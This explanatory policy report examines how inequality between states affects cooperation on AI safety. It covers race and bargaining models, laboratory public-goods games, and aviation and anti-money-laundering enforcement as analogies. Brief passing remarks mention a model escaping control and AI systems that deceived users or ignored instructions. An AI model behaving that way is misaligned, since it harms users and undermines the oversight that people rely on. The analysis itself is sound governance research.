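The best effort doesn't have to come from a leading AI state. Britain builds few notable models, but the results of AISI's tests of hacking ability are useful to any government that reads them. To help prevent biological attacks, a careful DNA supplier can check orders for dangerous sequences, but a buyer it refuses may find a less careful supplier abroad. A state without an AI industry can therefore be essential to preventing an AI-assisted attack.

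The states whose actions most affect safety also change over time. When a company first trains a model with dangerous hacking skills, the company's government is best placed to restrict it. If an open-weight equivalent appears four to seven months later, protection depends on whether hospitals, banks and police forces around the world are ready. Few countries can hire and train a capable team in that time, so help for the weakest would have to begin before the dangerous model exists.

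## How inequality affects cooperation in models and experiments

Somebody would have to pay for that help in advance, and states may fail to agree on who pays even if they all want protection. Researchers study this problem with formal models of what self-interested players would do and with laboratory games played for real money.

### A bargain that fails although both states want it

Suppose a rich state and a poor state can prevent a harm only if both follow a safety rule. Preventing it is worth 10 to the rich state and 4 to the poor one. Following the rule costs the rich state 3 but the poor state 5, because the poor state has to build a regulator from nothing.

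If both states followed the rule, they would together gain 14 and spend 8, for a net gain of 6. But the poor state would lose 1, so it refuses. The rich state then has no reason to follow the rule either, because spending 3 alone would prevent nothing. Three remedies could get the poor state to comply.

| Arrangement | Rich state's gain | Poor state's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
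| Both comply, with a side payment of 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both comply, with monitoring help that costs the rich state 1 and saves the poor state 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Both comply, under threat of a trade penalty of 2 | 7 | −1 |

A side payment works if it is more than the poor state's loss of 1 and less than the rich state's gain of 7. Help with monitoring works if it brings the poor state's cost below 4, and it can be cheaper than cash if several countries share a team of inspectors.

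A trade penalty works if the poor state would lose more than 1 from it. The poor state then complies to avoid the larger loss, but ends up worse off than if nobody had proposed the rule. Penalties are tempting for rich states because the rich state keeps its full gain of 7 and loses nothing by making the threat unless it has to carry it out. But a state that complies only under threat has good reason to do the minimum, and to stop once it finds other trading partners. Trager and colleagues would combine trade bans with monitoring as a service and shared benefits, so a poor state's view of their plan should depend on how much of each it includes.

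Inequality causes the problem here, but it doesn't reduce the joint gain. If each state valued protection at 7 and paid 4 for it, each would gain 3 and they would need no remedy. If protection were worth 13 to the rich state and 1 to the poor state, the smallest workable payment would rise from 1 to 4, but the rich state would gain 10 and could afford it. Greater inequality in benefits therefore raises both the payment the poor state needs and the amount the rich state can pay.

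Larger payments do require more trust on both sides, which is one reason to pay in stages, as the ozone treaty's fund does.

### How a lead affects safety in a race

States and companies that compete to build a powerful technology choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

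Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be as careful as its lead allows. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 0.6, and it chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to cut corners. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake it. In general:

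leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A lead of 0.6 would let the same leader be completely careful. In this model, inequality between teams makes a race safer, while greater enmity and additional teams make it more dangerous. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% at an enmity of 1 and 42% at an enmity of 0.5. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 83%. Nobody can measure real capabilities on this scale, so the direction of these changes matters more than the percentages.

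In the model, openness about capabilities can also make disaster more likely. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls to 50% if neither team knows either team's capability. A team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to take desperate risks.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they discover a large gap in capabilities, but cut safety drastically when they discover a small one. Overall, they find it safer for states to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own, except in races where a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues modelled the extreme case of such a race, in which the highest score always wins.

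### When a state that is behind cuts corners

A large lead is less reassuring if the state behind can gamble on a risky deployment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between two states over many periods. Each state gradually learns about a technology, and in each period it can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it can build raises a state's chance of winning, but also the chance of a disaster that harms both. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology safely, unless its rival wins first.

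A simplified version of the model shows when a state that is behind will risk deploying. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, and deploying now carries a 15% chance of disaster. A disaster would do it 1 unit of harm, and losing would do it less.

| State that is behind | Cost of losing | Chance of winning if it deploys | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it deploys | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
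| Capable, moderate rivalry | 0.3 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.315 | Waits |
| Capable, bitter rivalry | 0.6 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.48 | Deploys |
| Far behind, bitter rivalry | 0.6 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.63 | Waits |

The full model has the same pattern. The danger comes from a lagging country that badly wants to avoid losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it often becomes more careful, because its extra knowledge lets it get the same performance at less risk. Closing the gap can therefore make a race safer when countries badly want to avoid losing, but it makes the race more dangerous when they mind losing less or when the lagging country had no real chance.

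Most countries are too far behind to gamble in this way, but China may not be. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that each country's willingness to sign an agreement may depend heavily on that gap. Stafford and his co-authors' reasoning implies that a seven-month gap could be safe or dangerous, depending on how badly China expects to fare if it loses.

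In their model, help with safety can also make a disaster more likely. In the first row of the table, the state waits because deploying is slightly too risky. If it receives a method that cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to 12%, its expected loss from deploying falls to 0.294, so it deploys, and the chance that it causes a disaster rises from zero to 12%. In one of the draft's own examples, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17%, and neither does if the risk is above about 20%.

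A small safety improvement can thus increase the danger, even though a large one reduces it. This is a reason to be careful about sharing methods that make a hazardous system only slightly safer. The objection seems much weaker for helping a government investigate incidents or inspect data centres, because neither makes a hazardous system more tempting to deploy.

### When sharing knowledge keeps a rival out of the race

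The leader could also offer the lagging state something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models this bargain. Two states do AI research, which brings ordinary benefits but sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. At some unknown point, research also produces a transformative AI that gives whichever state develops it first a lasting advantage.

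Under the bargain, the lagging state stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the lagging state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the lagging state resumes research, both go back to racing. The leader benefits because it is sure to finish first, and the lagging state gets technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

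When the final prize is large and everyday AI is moderately valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is medium-sized. In one example, a state that is one discovery behind prefers to race. If it is two behind, both states accept the bargain. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken.

This is discouraging for the poorest states. A leader that shares technology only to remove a competitor has no reason to share it with Malawi, which is not a competitor. But in the model, if accidents in the weaker state would harm the leader enough, the leader will keep sharing however far ahead it is. The rich state in the opening example pays for a similar reason, since the poor state's compliance protects it.

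A leading state can sometimes get a rival to stop research by sharing technology when cash would fail. If the leader pays cash, the gap grows while the payments continue. Eventually the leader can stop paying, because the rival is too far behind to restart the race. The rival can foresee this, so it may refuse the money from the start. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to make its threat to restart the race credible. Stafford and Trager find that technology has this advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, and that in other cases only cash works.

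The bargain can hold even with some secrecy. If the leader can't see whether its rival is doing secret research, the rival may still comply when the final prize is distant or accidents would be very harmful. If the rival can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule, though the deal may collapse if the leader goes too long without a new discovery to share.

The bargain also requires the weaker state to accept second place, which is a harder problem. The Chinese government already objects to safety measures that could keep China from catching up, and under the bargain it would have to give up the transformative technology altogether.

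### Whether fear of catastrophe stops a race

In these models a state may hold back because it fears a disaster, but more recent findings differ on how much that fear helps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticise the case for racing, first set it out as a prisoner's dilemma like the one between AI companies. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore races, and both get 2.

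*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that mutual restraint between two states becomes stable once the expected harm from an uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Each state then wants to hold back if it expects the other to do so.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a race that is already under way. Suppose deploying a new AI costs 10 and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the deploying state gains 40. If it fails, each state loses 100. A state that deploys first can expect 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 − 10, or −40. If it waits, its rival deploys with the same chance of failure, and the waiting state can expect −50. Each state therefore deploys even though it expects a loss. Raising the loss from failure to 1,000 changes the two results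 to −490 and −500, so deploying first is still better by 10.

The two models differ on whether a state can help prevent catastrophe by holding back. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, so a state that waits faces the same catastrophe without the prize. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the rival may hold back too. That assumption would be more realistic if the states had an agreement and each could check that the other was complying.

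Tan also suggests sharing the prize. In the example above, promising the loser just over a quarter of the prize would remove the reason to deploy first. This resembles a side payment, but the winner would have to share the prize after becoming much more powerful, and the loser might not trust it to do so.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines inequality more directly. In its model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or pause, and a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which small differences in capability matter a great deal. It gives the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

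| Outcome | Cost of catastrophe, equal rivals | Cost of catastrophe, leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Leader pauses and laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Inequality can help or hinder cooperation. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 3, equal rivals could both pause if they trusted each other, but with unequal rivals, the laggard would race while the leader paused. If the harm is set at 5, unequal rivals would both pause even without trust, while equal rivals would still need it. A leader far ahead loses little by pausing, and when the catastrophe is bad enough, even the laggard would rather lose safely than take the risks needed for a chance to win.

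Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Their evidence on governments predates the turn in American policy described earlier. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These points don't affect the mathematics, but they are reasons for caution about how close governments are to the threshold.

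A model that lets competitors change speed at any time makes secrecy look worse. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies whose profits grow with their own capabilities and shrink with their rival's. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster can happen only when the best AI gets ahead of it. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever AI is ahead, two limits determine what the companies do:

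lower limit = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper limit = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible speed of AI development, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is below the lower limit, the companies can't sustain a safe pace. Between the limits, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects. Above the upper limit, constant racing is no longer stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint.

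Fudenberg and Koh describe a cooperative outcome in which a leader that is level with safety research slows down while its rival catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. They think their model might also apply to the United States and China. If it does, the United States may not be able to have both a stable slowdown and a permanent lead, the two aims of Amodei's combination of pacing and chip controls.

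Secrecy makes the slowdown harder to sustain. A company that hides its newest model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so at intermediate levels of risk, cooperation continues only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer because the teams they modeled choose once and can't react to each other. Governments and companies can react, so the case for openness is stronger when they expect an agreement to last.

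### Laboratory games about a shared loss

Real people may be more generous than the players in these models, or may make more arithmetic mistakes. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested 30 groups of six students. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it.

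Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. A student who gave a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody in the group gave anything, each student could expect to keep only €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. More groups succeeded when the risk was higher, but half still failed at 90%, where reaching the target with fair shares would have left each student with five times as much, on average, as everyone giving nothing.

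Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added inequality to the game in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*. They kept the group size, each player's €40 and the €120 target, and set the risk of loss at 50%. A computer fixed the contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, every player gave €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players gave €4 a round and three gave nothing, which left the first three with €28 each and the others with €40. Some groups could also announce how much they planned to give, but the announcements weren't binding.

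| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Non-binding announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made cooperation harder, and talking seems to have removed most of the difference. But with ten groups in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between five and two about a third of the time.

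After the third round, an unequal group still needed €84. If each richer player gave €20 and each poorer one €8, all six would finish with €20 each. Successful groups tended to move towards equality in this way, with richer players showing early that they would give more. An early, visible contribution from rich countries might similarly help an AI fund.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied a different obstacle in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*. Students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players could propose a target and make pledges before contributing.

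About eight in ten groups reached the target when players knew what it was, whether or not they also knew the exact size of the loss. When the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and almost every group suffered the loss.

The payoffs explain much of this. If the target is known to be 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a player who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15. If the target is unknown, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the giver, who also gets a 5-cent return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so all of them would be better off if everyone gave, even though no player gains from giving an expensive chip.

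For AI, this suggests that governments need to agree on where the danger begins, even if they disagree about how terrible a catastrophe would be. Nobody knows which combination of abilities would let a model escape control. Better tests could reduce this uncertainty, but a small improvement might not be enough. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered only once uncertainty about the target was fairly small.

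### What student groups can say about states

A student in these experiments may lose €40, while a government that gives up an AI industry may lose an election or a war. Higher stakes could make governments more careful, but they also make cheating more rewarding. A student who wants to be generous can simply contribute, whereas a government must also satisfy voters, companies and armies.

The games also leave out much of what makes AI agreements difficult. The players see every contribution after it is made, whereas a state can hide a training run. The players also agree on the size of the target, or at least on the range it could fall in, and none can gain power over the others by refusing to contribute. These differences probably make cooperation easier in the laboratory. But states can negotiate for years, write treaties and punish one another, which the student players could not.

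The experiments are therefore poor evidence about how often states will succeed, but better evidence about what makes success more or less likely, because the researchers changed one condition at a time. The most convincing result is the collapse of cooperation when the target was unknown, since the effect was very large and matched what theory predicted. The effect of inequality is less certain, and the inequality tested was mild. Richer players had €40 and poorer ones €28, while average incomes in the richest countries can be a hundred times those in the poorest.

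None of these games tested the three remedies in the opening example either. Richer players could contribute more to the common account, but they couldn't pay a poorer player directly, reduce that player's costs or threaten a penalty. An experiment could give pairs of players the same costs and benefits as the two states and let the richer player choose a remedy. Repeated rounds would show whether players who complied under threat stopped complying sooner than those who were paid or helped.

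## Aviation safety, where market access enforces one standard

Every country has to meet the same civil aviation safety standards, whatever its income. When a government supervises its airlines badly, the United States and the European Union can restrict those airlines' flights, and richer states and companies often pay for part of the work to improve supervision. Trager and colleagues based their proposed International AI Organization partly on this system, so aviation's record is a useful test of whether trade pressure can get countries at different levels of development to meet one standard.

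### How ICAO audits governments

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. Its elected council adopts standards for everything from pilots' licences to accident investigations. A government that departs from a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, but ICAO can't fine the government or ground its airlines.

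Accidents increased in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began auditing its members. The auditors examine governments and leave the airlines to national regulators. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, they used a set of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. The questions cover eight "critical elements", including aviation law, qualified staff, inspections and the correction of known problems. The score is a simple percentage:

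score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that satisfies the auditors on 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70%. Every question counts equally, so ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to flight safety. When a government can't ensure that its airlines meet the standards, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern".

The average score across 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO reports the scores by region, not by income, but comparing Europe with Africa gives a rough idea of the gap between richer and poorer states.

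| Average score, 2014 to 2024 (%) | World | Europe and North Atlantic | Eastern and southern Africa | West and central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 to 78.3 | 78.9 to 84.5 | 58.8 to 73.5 | 67.9 to 82.6 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 to 63.2 | 56.6 to 67.3 | 31.3 to 59.8 | 34.5 to 61.0 |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6 to 63.1 | 74.7 to 76.8 | 33.7 to 46.4 | 34.5 to 48.5 |
| Correcting known problems | 55.1 to 57.1 | 69.3 to 70.5 | 24.0 to 37.6 | 28.5 to 35.7 |

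West and Central Africa has almost caught up with Europe on aviation law but is still 34.8 points behind on correcting known problems. A government can copy another country's regulations fairly quickly, but to enforce them it needs to pay inspectors every year and let them ground an airline that may belong to the state.

When ICAO compared each country's latest audit with its previous one, scores had risen in 50 countries by an average of 20.8 points and fallen in 39 by an average of 15.3. An international AI body would therefore have to keep checking states after certifying them.

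ICAO lets a state that lacks staff delegate some inspections to a regional body or another state, but the state remains responsible for the results. ICAO also depends on borrowed staff. China and the United States both lend experts to its audit programme for long periods, according to ICAO (2025), so rivals can evidently cooperate on this kind of technical work. However, ICAO postponed ten planned audit activities between 2022 and 2024 because governments asked it to. It found 11 significant safety concerns in those three years. At the end of 2024, nine concerns were still open, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

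### How the United States and the EU restrict flights

In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then began developing a programme to judge whether other countries supervised their airlines properly. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* uses ICAO's standards and the same eight critical elements, and gives each country a pass (Category 1) or a fail (Category 2).

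When a country fails the FAA's safety assessment, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. This happened to Costa Rica's airlines after the FAA downgraded the country in 2019, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA can go further and recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke the airlines' permission to operate, according to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, a guide to the programme.

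The FAA rates only countries that have a stake in the American market. Since 2013 it has removed a country from its list if the country's airlines have neither flown to the United States nor shared flights with American airlines for four years, and its regulator has had little contact with the FAA. As a result, the list of countries that fail is short and omits many of the poorest states. 24/7 Tempo counted eight entries in 2021: Bangladesh, Curaçao, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Thailand, Venezuela and a group of small Caribbean states. The FAA added Mexico that May.

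The EU's list covers more countries. It dates from 2006, after several crashes of foreign airliners killed European citizens. According to Pierobon (2016), investigators found that poor oversight was a common factor. The EU can ban a single airline or every airline that a country has certified. In June 2026, 154 airlines were banned, according to *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), Kurzy.cz's copy of the official announcement. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose regulators the EU considered inadequate. Twelve of the 16 are in Africa, and none is rich.

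In November 2009 the EU had blanket bans on 15 countries (Werfelman, 2010, *Checking the List*). The total has hardly changed since, although some countries have left the list and others have joined. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Sierra Leone were on both the 2009 list and the more recent one.

| Country | Restriction | Time until the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|
| India | FAA downgrade, January 2014 | 1 year 2 months |
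| Mexico | FAA downgrade, May 2021 | 2 years 4 months |
| Malaysia | FAA downgrade, November 2019 | 2 years 11 months |
| Thailand | FAA downgrade, December 2015 | 9 years 4 months |
| Indonesia | EU ban, 2007 | About 11 years for the last airlines |
| Kyrgyz Republic | EU ban, October 2006 | 19 years 8 months |
| Armenia | EU ban, June 2020 | Still banned in June 2026 |

The table can't show which method works faster, because the cases are selected and an American downgrade is milder than a European ban. Among these cases, recovery took from about a year to a generation. A country with a large airline industry has more to lose and more money to spend on inspectors, which probably helped India and Mexico, but Thailand also has a large industry and needed nine years.

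Restricted states have little say in these decisions. ICAO gives every member a vote in its assembly, but American officials decide the FAA's ratings and European officials decide the EU's bans, without a vote for the states affected. Even Nicholas Sabatini, a former FAA safety chief, complained early on about the blacklists that "you don't know what the criteria are" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). The EU now lets an airline read the evidence, reply in writing and appear before the committee that advises on bans, according to the text of the decision in Europalov's *Luftfartsselskaper underlagt driftsforbud i EU/EØS-området ('sikkerhetslisten') pr. 8.6.2026* (2026).

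### The Kyrgyz Republic's twenty years on the list

The Kyrgyz Republic, a Central Asian country of about seven million people, shows how pressure and help can combine. European experts visited in September 2006 and found that the aviation authority lacked the capacity to enforce ICAO's standards, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026). Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main place of business in another country. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in October.

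In effect, the Kyrgyz Republic had become a lax jurisdiction for foreign operators. Established AI companies have shown little sign of moving abroad to avoid safety rules, but these airlines didn't have to move, because they only needed a certificate from a government that did little to check them.

After ten years of exclusion from Europe, the country still lacked a competent regulator. ICAO audited it in 2016, gave it a score of 65.28%, and declared two significant safety concerns, one about personnel licensing and one about aircraft operations.

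ICAO then organised a project to fix the problems, which ran from February 2017 to May 2019. ICAO's *Another “No Country Left Behind” success* describes 11 missions to the country. Fifteen Kyrgyz inspectors received training, and foreign experts helped improve their handbooks. The government also rewrote much of its aviation law, gave the authority more money and let it hire new inspectors. By the end, the country had resolved both concerns, and its score had risen to 72.41%.

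Foreigners paid for much of this work. ICAO used its regular budget and a voluntary safety fund. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent experts, and training schools in France, Britain and Singapore gave Kyrgyz inspectors free places. The EU ran a separate project to help Kyrgyzstan meet the standards while still keeping the country's airlines out of the EU. Airbus, which sells aircraft to airlines in the region, paid for safety workshops.

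The project was probably inexpensive. Staff from ICAO's regional office spent 71 working days on it, which would cost about $107,000 at $1,500 a day. The lent experts and free courses would add to that, but a few rich states could easily pay for dozens of such projects.

The EU kept its ban for another seven years. ICAO inspections in 2023 and 2024 brought Kyrgyzstan's score to 85.76%, Interfax (2026) reports. In March 2026, President Sadyr Japarov asked executives from Airbus and the leasing company BBAM to help get the country off the list. The same month, the state airports company agreed to buy two Airbus jets from BBAM.

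As part of the final reforms, the authority reassessed every airline between December 2025 and February 2026, and the number with active certificates fell from 21 to eight. The EU lifted the ban in June 2026, although it still found weaknesses in training and record-keeping. The airports company expects six more European checks over three years, according to 24.kg's *EU blacklist removal*.

The timing suggests that help achieved in about two years what the ban alone had not in ten. Without the ban, though, the government would have had much less reason to act against its own operators. ICAO was satisfied on its two concerns in 2019, and the government closed most of its airlines only when it was trying to leave the European list.

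The ban may also have worked slowly because the country barely served the European market and so lost little by being shut out. Direct flights to Germany, the first planned European route, have to wait for the two Airbus jets, which should arrive in March 2027. A ban on their AI exports would give the poorest states just as little reason to hurry.

Nigeria, which faced no blanket European ban, improved faster. Its score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Nigeria is much larger and has a bigger airline industry to support a regulator, so its example may not help Sierra Leone much. Still, Nigeria's progress shows that a developing country can correct most of its failings in three years once its government decides to.

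### Whether audits and bans prevented accidents

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline safety* (2024) that a passenger boarding a flight in 1968–1977 had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed. The risk fell to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. In the latest period, the risk in the least safe group of countries was still more than 30 times that in the safest.

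The accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), then fell to 2.2 in 2025 (ICAO, *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*). Fatal accidents dropped from ten to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts accidents differently and puts the 2025 rate at 1.32 per million flights, slightly above its five-year average of 1.27.

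It is much harder to say how much of the long improvement came from audits and bans. ICAO's report on its audits shows far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level of 1975–1999. But by Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the risk had already fallen by almost three-quarters before the audits began. Better aircraft, warning systems and pilot training would have reduced it further anyway, and ICAO itself includes technology among the causes.

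The Flight Safety Foundation reported around 2011 that ICAO had also found lower accident rates in countries with higher audit scores. The correlation is consistent with good oversight preventing crashes, but it can't separate that effect from other causes. Effective governments tend to score higher in the audits, and their countries may also have better airports, richer airlines and newer aircraft.

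A stronger study would compare the change in countries after a restriction with the change over the same period in similar countries that faced none. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* uses this method, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the economic effects of the FAA's 2019 decision. Accidents are harder to study this way because they are rare. At the 2025 global rate, a country with 50,000 flights a year would average about one accident every nine years. If a ban halved the risk, the average would fall to one every 18 years, and ten years of records would be too few to detect the difference reliably.

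There is better evidence that bans affect what regulators and airlines do. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined 172 air cargo companies that the EU had banned or singled out after inspections. Eighty of them also appeared in reports on arms trafficking and similar activities, and 53 of those 80 later lost their certificates. Some national regulators may have been responding to the trafficking reports, but SIPRI found that the European measures had caused these companies unprecedented disruption.

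The European Commission, which runs the list, considers it a success, and its *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) calls the list a strong incentive for other countries to improve. That is plausible for countries whose airlines want to fly to Europe. But the Commission was judging its own policy, and the long stays on the list show that an incentive is often not enough.

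### What a listing for money laundering costs

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that the G7 countries created in 1989, puts pressure on governments through banks. Banks see a greater risk in countries on its grey list, the milder of its two lists, so they make extra checks, charge more or drop customers. They do this even though grey-listing doesn't require anyone to stop doing business with a country.

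The cost to a poor country can be large. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies. They estimated that a grey listing reduced the money flowing in from abroad by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016), found a milder effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent didn't change, and there was little evidence of harm to trade. The two estimates measure different things. Investors may also avoid a grey-listed country for other reasons, such as a debt crisis, which would make listing look more expensive than it is. Even if the true cost were a tenth of the higher estimate, a $10 billion economy would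 lose $76 million, enough to pay for many projects like the Kyrgyz one.

FATF also drew complaints that it punished countries with no voice in it. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, many of them small islands and none of them members. Caribbean governments objected that a club of mostly rich states had written the rules and then judged outsiders by them. FATF has since included more countries through regional bodies and listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

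In October 2024 FATF changed its rules so that the least developed countries would normally avoid the review that leads to a listing, unless they posed a significant risk, and would get more time to improve. FATF kept one set of standards for everyone but enforced them less strictly for the poorest countries, which amounts to a differentiated obligation. An AI agreement could do the same, though a dangerous model would be just as dangerous on a poor country's servers.

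### Which treaties achieve their aims

Trager and his co-authors cite a review by Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), which brings together 224 studies and statistically analyses the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on human rights, the environment, security and several other subjects mostly did not. Of the design choices open to negotiators, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make the less successful treaties work better.

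This evidence supports trade bans less than it may seem to. Trade treaties may succeed because governments and companies want the trade. An AI safety treaty enforced through trade would still be about safety, so only the finding on enforcement applies to it directly. Governments may also be more willing to accept enforcement in treaties they already intend to obey, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

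Aviation is also an imperfect fit for the review, because the FAA's downgrades and the EU's bans rest on American and European law. The ozone treaty is a closer match for the proposed AI regime because its members wrote trade restrictions into the agreement itself.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

Regulators can enforce a flight ban because they can see aircraft. European inspectors check foreign planes on the ground, and air traffic controllers receive an alert when a banned airline tries to enter European airspace. An AI model, by contrast, can reach users through an ordinary internet connection.

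A flight ban also does little harm to whoever imposes it. The EU loses a few flights from small airlines and directly protects its own travellers, so it has good reason to act even if nobody else does. Cutting off a country's AI products could do the EU much more harm, and it wouldn't stop anyone in that country from attacking a European hospital with a downloaded model.

Passengers support the bans because an unsafe airline endangers them. Only 8% of Europeans say they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, though just 12% check the list before flying, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). People who use AI to write malware or design a pathogen mostly endanger others, and may even prefer a model with weak safeguards.

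Aviation standards also rest on decades of accident investigations. Wreckage, flight recorders and witnesses usually let investigators work out what went wrong, and ICAO can concentrate on five types of accident that have caused the most deaths. AI developers often can't explain why a model deceived its users or ignored an instruction, so it would be hard to write an equivalent of ICAO's 790 audit questions for preventing such failures.

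Mature standards can change slowly without losing their value. ICAO published new audit questions at the end of 2024 and gave governments until July 2025 to prepare for them. The AI developer Moonshot usually releases a major new model in about the same time. Even with stable standards, accident investigation is the weakest area in ICAO's audits, with a score of 56.1%, because many states lack the laws, staff or money for it. AI incident investigators would face the same shortages and have less settled science to work with.

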